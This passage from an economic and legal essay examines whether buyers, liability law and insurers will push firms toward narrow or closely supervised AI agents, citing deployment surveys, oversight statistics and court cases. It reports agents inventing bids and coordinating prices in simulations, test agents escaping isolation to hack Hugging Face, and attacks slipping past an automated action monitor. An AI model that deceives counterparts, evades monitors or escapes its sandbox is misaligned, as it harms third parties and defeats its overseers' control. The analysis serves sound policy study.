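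It is also unclear what the design would cost a buyer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but its formal claims about accuracy describe what happens as data and computing grow without limit, whereas customers compare products at a given price. The design's central rule also forbids training the predictor by rewarding it for results in the world, a method developers now use to improve agents.

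LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate the main components at scale. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' AI systems. A buyer would pay for the guardrail in addition to a strategically aware agent.

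### What the cheapest techniques produce

Carlsmith's second argument, that available techniques could bring strategically aware AI to market, holds up well for work that depends on language. The cheapest specialists start from general models, and even the filtered models are trained on broad text with one subject removed. No seller has a demonstrated way to supply, at any price, a capable language model that lacks an understanding of power. However, this evidence supports only part of his claim, because the experiments measured models' knowledge, not whether the models use it to plan.

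The commercial incentive to deploy strategically aware AI is much weaker where a developer can express the job in numbers and rules, as with AutoVend's stock controller. A seller could offer a similar system for reordering brackets today, although it couldn't answer the supplier's emails.

The main obstacle for language models is not knowing which text to remove. If researchers could identify the right text, and removing it did little damage, the filtering itself might add only about 1% to the cost of a training run. But somebody would have to pay for that research, and for a test that could convince customers the filtering had worked. As with the flammable tables, buyers might be just as happy with the safer product and still never ask for it.

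## What firms, users and governments buy now

Firms that use AI agents mostly run general models within tight limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 such agents and a survey of 306 people who build them, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were serving real users, either fully or on trial.

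### General models in fixed workflows

Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, mostly the best that the leading developers sold at the time. They usually tried the most powerful models they could get and kept whichever did the job best. Teams described running costs as negligible next to the pay of the doctors and engineers whose time the agent saved. Fourteen teams did no further training on their model, because it takes a lot of work and they might have to repeat it whenever the developer replaced the model. The small specialised models that Belcak and colleagues recommend would save money, but most of these firms didn't mind the expense. One exception was a team that had so much infrastructure maintenance to automate that it trained an open model on its company's own processors.

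The same firms gave these models very little freedom. Sixteen of the 20 teams laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Another investigates software failures but can only write reports for engineers, who make any changes. One team let its agent explore freely, but only in an isolated test environment. Of the 60 survey respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said it took fewer than five.

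These firms bought general models and restricted their deployment, as ExxonMobil did. A purchasing department that follows their example would install a model whose general knowledge includes what a monopoly is, limit it to filling in a form, and have a manager review the form. Large vendors now sell tools for building such limits. Salesforce's Agent Script, introduced in 2025, lets a company set fixed rules for some of an agent's steps and leave the others to a language model.

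About 80% of respondents wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to save working hours. Strategic awareness wasn't among the reasons the firms gave. The insurance agent might win more approvals if it understood what makes an insurer give in, but its fixed sequence of steps leaves it little chance to use that understanding. Any understanding of power came with models the firms had chosen for their performance on a particular job.

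The survey also gives some evidence against Gwern's argument that waiting for people will push buyers towards full automation. Two-thirds of respondents could accept waiting minutes or longer for the agent to respond. Interviewed teams said that agents this slow were still about ten times faster than the people who previously did the work, and some teams ran their agents overnight. A firm that collects the results in the morning loses little if a manager spends ten minutes checking them. Only five of the 20 agents, including some that talk to people by voice, had to respond in real time.

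Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas, so the percentages may not hold for firms in general. The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much an agent could do wrong. The manufacturer's agent could sign a five-year supply contract at its third step, while another agent could read a thousand price lists without changing anything.

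### Paying for results

Vendors have usually charged for access to an agent or for the computing it uses, whether or not it succeeds. Some now charge for results. Intercom, for example, launched its customer-service agent Fin at 99 cents for each question it resolved.

This arrangement gives the vendor a reason to make the agent reliable, since the vendor earns nothing from failures, but it can also give the vendor a reason to remove human checks. Suppose a vendor earns $1 per resolved question and spends 10 cents on computing for every question, resolved or not. If it also pays a person 40 cents to check each answer, the agent resolves 95 of every 100 questions and the vendor makes $45. Without the checks, the agent resolves 85 and the vendor makes $75. If each unresolved question costs the buyer $5 in lost business, removing the checks costs the buyer another $50 per 100 questions and saves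 it only $10 in fees, leaving it $40 worse off while the vendor gains $30. The buyer could agree to pay for the checks, but it would then need a way to verify that they were being done.

A vendor paid a share of savings would have a more direct reason to supply strategic awareness. With a 10% share, it would earn $10,000 from an agent that cut the price of the manufacturer's $5 million of parts by 2%. It would earn more if the agent could tell which suppliers were desperate. It would also earn more if the agent invented competing bids, but the manufacturer would have to deal with the suppliers who found out. A buyer that wants an agent to spot desperate suppliers but not to invent bids has to specify this in the contract, because the invoice won't show how the agent got the lower prices.

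### How closely programmers supervise

Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can choose how closely to supervise it. For most of the product's life, users had to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% among people with 750 sessions.

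The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between messages from the user), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

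By August 2026, Anthropic had evidence that asking users to approve an agent's actions gave little protection. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. Most of the requests were probably harmless, which could explain the high approval rate. To test whether users would catch a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

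Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands near the start of the session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check of the same commands blocked 89%.

The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, and they might have been more careful with their own. Anthropic also sells the automated check, so it has an interest in the results. An overcautious check could catch most dangerous commands too, but about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one block, which suggests that the check isn't constantly stopping work. Even allowing generously for these problems, a person who approves nearly everything is a weak safeguard.

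These results make other evidence of human oversight look less reassuring. In February, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through its general programming service. If those people behaved like the testers, many of them would be the kind of reviewer Carlsmith describes, who doesn't meaningfully constrain the system. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler, probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

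Users took more care over plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposed for a whole job, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Some of the rejected plans may have needed only a small correction, but the difference fits Drexler's prediction that people will let machines handle fast, routine steps and keep the larger decisions for themselves.

Anthropic responded by making the automated check the default for individuals and small teams. A separate classifier now reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Large companies at first had to turn the new setting on themselves, and Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before making it the default. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's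 actions when it makes serious changes to live systems.

The change gives the agent more autonomy without giving it unlimited permission, because much of the supervision is now automated. Gwern's choice between waiting for a person and letting the agent act leaves out this option. An automated check takes almost no time, so firms competing on speed have little reason to remove it. Its reliability against an agent trying to get past it is less certain. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

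### Personal agents

Some people give agents access to much more than their code. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's own computer and can use email, calendars and messaging accounts. Its popularity is good evidence that a sizeable group will give up control for convenience. But people who install experimental software are probably not typical, and neither are the programmers who use Claude Code. Programmers can also undo most of an agent's mistakes, which isn't possible with an email sent to the wrong person.

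Personal agents could also create modest demand for AI that understands other people. To handle an inbox well, an agent has to know which clients its owner must not offend and which invitations the owner is expected to accept. This requires some of the same knowledge as strategic awareness about who can do what to whom, though few owners would call it that. Owners may find it difficult to choose an agent for this understanding. The customers in Project Deal barely noticed which negotiator got them better prices, and an owner will notice much sooner that an agent keeps asking for permission.

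### What armed forces want

The US military has shown that it wants AI without limits set by the seller. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

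The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A federal court in California had earlier ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The immediate question in this dispute was who sets the AI's limits, so it doesn't show that the government wanted the most autonomous AI it could get. An army can reject a vendor's restrictions and still require an officer to approve every strike, just as a manufacturer might refuse software that let the vendor veto its orders but still have its own purchasing manager approve them. The argument the court accepted concerns obedience. A military customer worries that its model might serve someone else's purposes at a critical moment,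 and it would have the same worry about a model with purposes of its own.

The Pentagon is also buying autonomy. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines* (2026) reports plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite the military's drone programmes and begin operating by October 2027. Like a high-frequency trading system, a drone that loses its radio link needs autonomy because it can't wait for instructions. But many drones could do their work with narrow models that recognise vehicles and avoid trees, so a large drone budget would be poor evidence of demand for strategic awareness.

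Military planning is better evidence that buyers want strategically aware models. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, announced Thunderforge, a project led by Scale AI to bring AI agents into planning and war games for whole regions. A system that plans at this level has to represent what the other side can do, which ports and supply routes matter, and what would happen if an ally withdrew. This comes close to Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness, and here the buyer wants the understanding itself. The announced purpose is to help human planners, who would supervise the system, so the project is much weaker evidence for the second part of the commercial claim, that buyers will let these models act freely.

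A general can want both strategic awareness and obedience from an AI system without contradiction. Armies have long wanted staff officers who understand the whole war and still follow orders. A seller can demonstrate understanding in a war game, but obedience is harder to demonstrate because it matters most in situations that neither the seller nor the army can rehearse.

### Whether caution fades as agents improve

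Pan and colleagues' results mostly support the view that, for the period they studied, the limits on agents were a temporary response to mistakes rather than a lasting preference for control. In their survey, 38% of respondents gave technical performance, including reliability, as their highest priority, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Teams limited the number of steps agents could take because the problems were complex, the models' planning was unpredictable and long runs were slow.

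In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts shop. The best model they tested in December 2025 failed about 40% of them. The stronger models used their tools competently but missed what people meant. When a customer wrote that their son had bought something without permission, the package had just arrived and a refund was urgent, GPT-5 didn't recognise the message as a request to return the item. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the limits firms put on agents reflect real gaps in ability.

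If so, the limits should loosen as the gaps close, and by some measures they are closing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

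Agents have improved similarly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to results released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Neither figure is close to the reliability that a buyer needs before it stops checking. The manufacturer in the earlier example wanted at least 249 good orders out of 250, a success rate of 99.6%. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. If *H* is its time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

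2^(−*t*/*H*).

With a horizon of 27 hours, the agent succeeds 99.6% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about nine minutes. In March 2025 the equivalent figure was about 21 seconds. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the agent would reach the same success rate on one-hour tasks in about ten months. On this simple model, buyers had good reason to keep their old limits through 2026, but those who still keep them at the end of 2027 may be doing so because they prefer control.

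Ordinary work is messier than the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from work done at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmark method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Some of the company's tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are, but this seems unlikely to explain most of so large a gap.

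OpenAI's figures also suggest that task length isn't the main problem. The company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). If failure were equally likely at every moment, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, and 46% would fall to about 21% rather than 35%.

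The kind of task seems to matter more. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A firm with results like these has no reason to loosen or tighten its limits everywhere. It could let agents watch the training runs by themselves and keep a programmer in charge of the difficult code. Similarly, the manufacturer could let agents handle reorders and keep a person in charge of new suppliers.

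Progress is hardest to confirm on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They rated the newer models' attempts as borderline acceptable, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier. Developers find it harder to train models on this kind of work, including merger strategy and long-term planning, because nobody can quickly check the answers. Buyers will therefore probably loosen their limits last in the jobs where strategic awareness would be most valuable.

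### Whether permissions have widened

Some programmers now let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work longer without interruption. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people supervising the agent less because it fails less.

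Reliability can't be the whole explanation. The longest stretches grew smoothly, with no jump when Anthropic released a better model, and they shortened a little after mid-January as many new users arrived. Anthropic suggests that trust builds slowly and that users could already have allowed the agents more autonomy. Fatigue from answering permission requests probably contributed too, since Anthropic has found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

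People also supervise less closely when they run several agents at once. In October, the typical OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of computing a day on agents, at list prices. For more than two-thirds of researchers there, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running together, too many for anyone to read every step. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. At Anthropic, Claude led under 1% of AI research and development work in February and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised.

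AI companies are the most enthusiastic buyers of their own products, and software is unusually easy to test and undo. Pan and colleagues' survey covers a much wider range of firms, but it ended in October 2025. A second survey of the same firms would best show whether those such as banks and hospitals have loosened their limits on agents since then. If the share of agents that stop within ten steps had fallen from 68% to, say, 30%, unreliability would seem to explain most of the caution in 2025.

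Some of the caution will probably last, because people use approval for more than catching errors. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Pan and colleagues think firms may deliberately keep human involvement in the design of their agents. Even if a perfectly reliable purchasing agent calculated what the manufacturer would save by dropping a supplier of thirty years, the owner might still want to decide whether to do it.

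## Whether law makes the buyer or seller pay for harm

A firm has reason to be careful if it loses money when its agent makes a mistake. When the agent harms somebody else, the firm's caution depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for. If a purchasing agent deceives a foundry, the foundry's loss is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the agent's buyer and seller, unless the law makes the buyer or seller pay.

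Suppose a manufacturer could earn $2 million a year more with a strategically aware agent than with a narrowed one, but the strategic agent would raise the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 0.5% to 3%. The extra expected harm is 2.5% of $100 million, or $2.5 million a year, so a firm that had to pay for all of it would keep the narrowed agent. A firm with only $40 million in assets can't pay more than that, so its extra expected cost is 2.5% of $40 million, or $1 million a year, and it would deploy the strategic agent.

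Leaving aside any dislike of risk, a firm deploys the strategic agent when

extra profit > *q* × Δ*p* × min(*H*, *A*),

where Δ*p* is the rise in the yearly chance of an accident, *H* is the harm, *A* is what the firm owns and *q* is the chance that the victims can make it pay. In this example, any firm worth less than $80 million deploys the strategic agent even if victims always win in court. A firm rich enough to pay the full $100 million still deploys it if victims win less than 80% of the time.

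Economists call the first of these gaps the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such a company is too willing to build the plant and may also spend too little on running it safely.

Shavell found that the lack of care is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it was careless, than under strict liability, where it pays whenever it causes harm. Suppose that having managers approve the strategic agent's orders costs $1.1 million a year and brings the risk back down to 0.5%. Under strict liability, approval saves the $40 million firm only $1 million a year in expected payments, less than approval costs, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, if courts accept approval as sufficient care, approval saves the firm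 its whole expected payment of $1.2 million, so the firm hires the managers, but victims of the remaining accidents get nothing.

### Blaming the software

A firm might try to avoid paying damages by arguing that its AI acted on its own. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline refused his claim because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel, and it told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, interpreted this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

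The decision has become a standard example, but it is a weak precedent. Small-claims tribunals don't bind higher courts, and Air Canada lost a possible defence under its contract because it never submitted the contract. Rivers also found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won.

California has since ruled the excuse out. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

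The provision has limited power because it gives victims no new right to compensation. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much others are to blame. If the manufacturer's agent tricked a foundry into turning away another customer, the manufacturer could no longer argue in its defense that the agent had decided to lie by itself. It could still blame the vendor for selling an agent that lies, and the vendor could blame the manufacturer for letting the agent send unchecked messages. Neither could easily claim to be surprised, since Andon Labs has published several tests in which agents invented competing bids.

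### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is tougher on sellers, because a victim doesn't have to prove anybody was careless. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. According to the text on the Council of the European Union's website, software counts as a product, and its manufacturer is liable if a defect causes harm. A company that sells another developer's software under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. The maker of a defective component, which could include the developer of the underlying model, is also liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. Neither contracts nor national laws may limit what the victim can recover.

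The directive also helps victims with evidence, which is often the hardest part of a case about AI. A court can order a company to disclose relevant records, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can then rebut this presumption.

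These rules could raise *q* considerably for some kinds of harm, but they cover few of the harms a commercial agent is likely to cause. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. Neither a foundry that lost $3 million through an agent's lies nor a customer whose agent made bad trades would have a claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the customer bear its AI agent's losses, and points out that the directive doesn't cover lost money. Other national laws may still apply.

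A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Sellers of strategically aware models might find this defence useful, since a model could pass every test and then misbehave in a situation no one thought to test. But the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so each published experiment on deceptive agents makes the defence harder to use. Countries can also restrict the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

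Many countries will probably miss the deadline. Less than four months before it, the law firm Reed Smith found that three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished implementing the directive and five had made no known public progress. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) later reported that Austria's government had published a draft but not sent a bill to parliament, and that Bulgaria's draft hadn't reached parliament by November 27. Victims generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it, so the new rules will start at different times in different countries.

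A separate AI Liability Directive would have covered fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring such rules back. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes growing concern about harm that AI causes during testing, before anyone has sold it. The Product Liability Directive would leave a gap here, because it exempts manufacturers that prove they never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

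### Pricing software and antitrust law

US antitrust law has a stronger penalty for some of the misconduct that agents showed in simulated markets. Under the Sherman Act, competitors may not agree to fix prices, and victims who win a private case recover three times their losses. A firm that gained $1 million by overcharging its customers would owe them $3 million if they won. The expected damages exceed the gain if the chance of having to pay is more than one in three.

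The Sherman Act bans price-fixing only when there is an agreement. Agents that emailed each other minimum prices, as some did in the vending simulations, would leave a record that looks very much like an agreement, though courts have not yet settled how the law treats one that no human knew about. The ban would be much harder to apply to agents that kept prices high just by watching each other, because companies that match a rival's price independently generally break no law, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

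Governments have so far concentrated on software that several competitors share. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, for using competing landlords' private data. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to set rents. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices.

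These rules give firms a reason to limit an agent's information and contacts. A retailer could comply by denying its pricing agent access to competitors' private data and blocking its emails to their agents. It could still use a model capable of reasoning about why a cartel is profitable.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most important test of who pays for an agent's actions involves agents that no customer had bought. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly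 to learn how the test scored them. Breaking into another company's servers to learn this requires some understanding of what access makes possible, so it is closer to strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense than most commercial examples are.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California was singling out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that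 OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The case has just begun, and the allegations are unproven.

The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety. It wants a court to impose civil penalties, order OpenAI to change its practices and take away any profits from the risky ones. It isn't seeking compensation for Hugging Face. The size of the penalties would depend heavily on how the court counts violations, because California's unfair competition statute allows up to $2,500 for each one. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every misleading statement to every user could produce an enormous sum.

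Taking away profits only after an accident is a weak deterrent. In the manufacturer's case, a 3% chance of losing one year's extra $2 million is an expected loss of just $60,000. A court order to change how the company tests its agents could do more, because it works even if the company could never pay for the harm. But such an order might require only better isolation and monitoring, without making OpenAI's models any less strategically aware.

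The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that it had joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the break-in. If many states sue, OpenAI's expected cost will rise even if no single penalty is large.

### What an insurer can check

Insurance can, in principle, solve the judgment-proof problem. If the $40 million firm had to insure against the full $100 million, a fair premium would be $3 million a year with the strategic agent and $500,000 with the narrowed one. The $2.5 million difference exceeds the extra profit, so the firm would choose the narrowed agent.

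The firm is unlikely to buy this policy voluntarily. Without insurance, its expected payment with the strategic agent is only $1.2 million, so $1.8 million of the premium would cover harm it would not otherwise pay for. Shavell showed that a firm in this position buys cover only if it is risk-averse and has enough to lose.

Making insurance compulsory works only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. If it can't, every firm pays the same premium, and an insured firm has even less reason to be careful than one that could lose everything it owns. Requiring firms to have a minimum level of assets may then work better, according to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004). In the manufacturer's case, the minimum would be $80 million. But such a rule would exclude smaller firms that could have afforded the premium and used the agent safely.

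An insurer can check some precautions for AI agents much more easily than others. It can confirm that an agent has a $10,000 spending limit. It can also confirm that a manager's name is on every approval, but not that the manager read the order, so a discount for human approval could reward a safeguard that barely works. Checking whether a model understands power is harder still, since researchers have no accepted test for it. Insurers are therefore more likely to give discounts for restricted deployment than for narrow models.

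Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, began offering optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. If exclusions become common, large firms will carry more of the risk themselves and may become more cautious, but firms with few assets will have little reason to change.

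Some companies now sell insurance for harm caused by AI. Armilla, a Toronto company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pays for legal claims if an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. The policy might not pay if an agent performs as it did in the assessment and still ruins a supplier. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also launched in 2025, audits agents against its own safety standard and ties insurance to the result. Such audits could make restricted deployment cheaper, but confirming this would require several years of claims and premium data on similar agents, and the market is too new to have much.

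### The argument for legal limits

Some harms are too large for any firm or insurer to pay for. Carlsmith's argument concerns more than a trillion dollars of damage, of which a developer worth $100 billion could pay less than a tenth. If people had permanently lost control of AI, there might also be no court left to make the developer pay. Yoshua Bengio, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark argue that markets therefore can't be relied on to keep AI systems within safe bounds and that governments must set binding limits.

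Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development. He would cap the computing power developers can use, and in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he also proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, with lighter treatment for systems that lack one of these. Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) for national safety standards that would let companies sell controllable tool AI but not systems they can't control. Bengio also sees a need for regulation, because his Scientist AI can't stop competitors from building agents.

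Members of the US Congress have made several proposals along these lines, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the final text includes financial losses, that liability would cover much of what the European directive leaves out, such as the foundry's lost money. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

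Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and prohibit systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use.

Without an accepted test for strategic awareness, a regulator that wanted to ban it would have to use a stand-in such as computing power, which would also catch some harmless models. Shavell's general points about safety regulation also apply here. Regulation is only as good as the regulator's ability to write suitable rules, and a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm it still causes. He therefore suggests combining regulation with other remedies.

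Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will spread slowly, as other technologies have, argue against letting only a few companies build powerful models. They say this would concentrate power and make society more fragile, because it would rely on those few models. They prefer policies that help society withstand failures. This is a strong objection to licensing a handful of developers, but a weaker one to liability rules that apply equally to everyone.

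Governments also buy AI. The Pentagon rejected one developer's limits on military use. A law that exempted armed forces would leave out one of the few buyers with a clear demand for strategically aware AI.

Most of the firms Pan and colleagues studied restricted their agents without any law requiring it, because mistakes were expensive for the firms themselves. The claim that only rules can restrain AI is therefore too strong for ordinary business use. The case for legal limits is much stronger where an agent works well for its owner but harms strangers, or where the possible harm exceeds what the owner could pay.

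### Whether liability favours narrow models

Liability could change either the model or how a firm deploys it, and the likely result depends partly on who pays. A buyer decides what an agent may do but usually can't retrain it, so a buyer that has to pay for accidents will probably set spending limits and require approvals. A developer controls the training and has more reason to narrow the model if it has to pay, as it would under the SAFE AI draft. The two can divide the cost by contract, though, and Reed Smith advises companies to review those terms. A developer with enough bargaining power could make its business customers reimburse it, even where the law forbids it to limit a victim's claim.

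The developer also has cheaper options than narrowing the model. Automated checks and limited permissions are already on sale, but nobody sells a capable language model that lacks an understanding of power. Courts and insurers will mostly respond to accidents, so two models with equally good records will cost about the same to insure, even if only one is strategically aware. The strategically aware model might have the better record if it can predict that a deal would provoke a lawsuit.

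If the manufacturer pays for all harm, its better choice depends on how well its managers supervise the strategic agent. Without supervision, the strategic agent leaves it $500,000 a year worse off than the narrowed one. With approvals that cost $1.1 million and cut the risk to 0.5%, the strategic agent leaves it $900,000 better off. But if the managers catch only 13.6% of potential accidents, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the risk falls only to about 2.6% and the strategic agent leaves the manufacturer nearly $1.2 million worse off.

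An automated check that caught 89%, as Anthropic's did in the same study, would cut the risk to 0.33%, less than the narrowed agent's. But purchasing accidents may be harder to catch than dangerous commands, and an agent that understands the check may learn to avoid it. If the check kept working, the manufacturer would have no reason to give up the strategic agent, even under full liability.

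## Whether competition punishes firms that hold back

A manufacturer that narrows its purchasing agent, even for good reasons, can suffer if its competitors don't do the same. If a rival's unrestricted agent buys parts for 2% less, and parts make up half the cost of the product, the rival can charge about 1% less and keep the same margin. The damage depends on how many customers would switch to save 1%, how easily the manufacturer could copy the rival, and how suppliers respond once they know what kind of agent they are dealing with. Narrowed agents may therefore survive even if strategic ones are useful.

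### The selection argument

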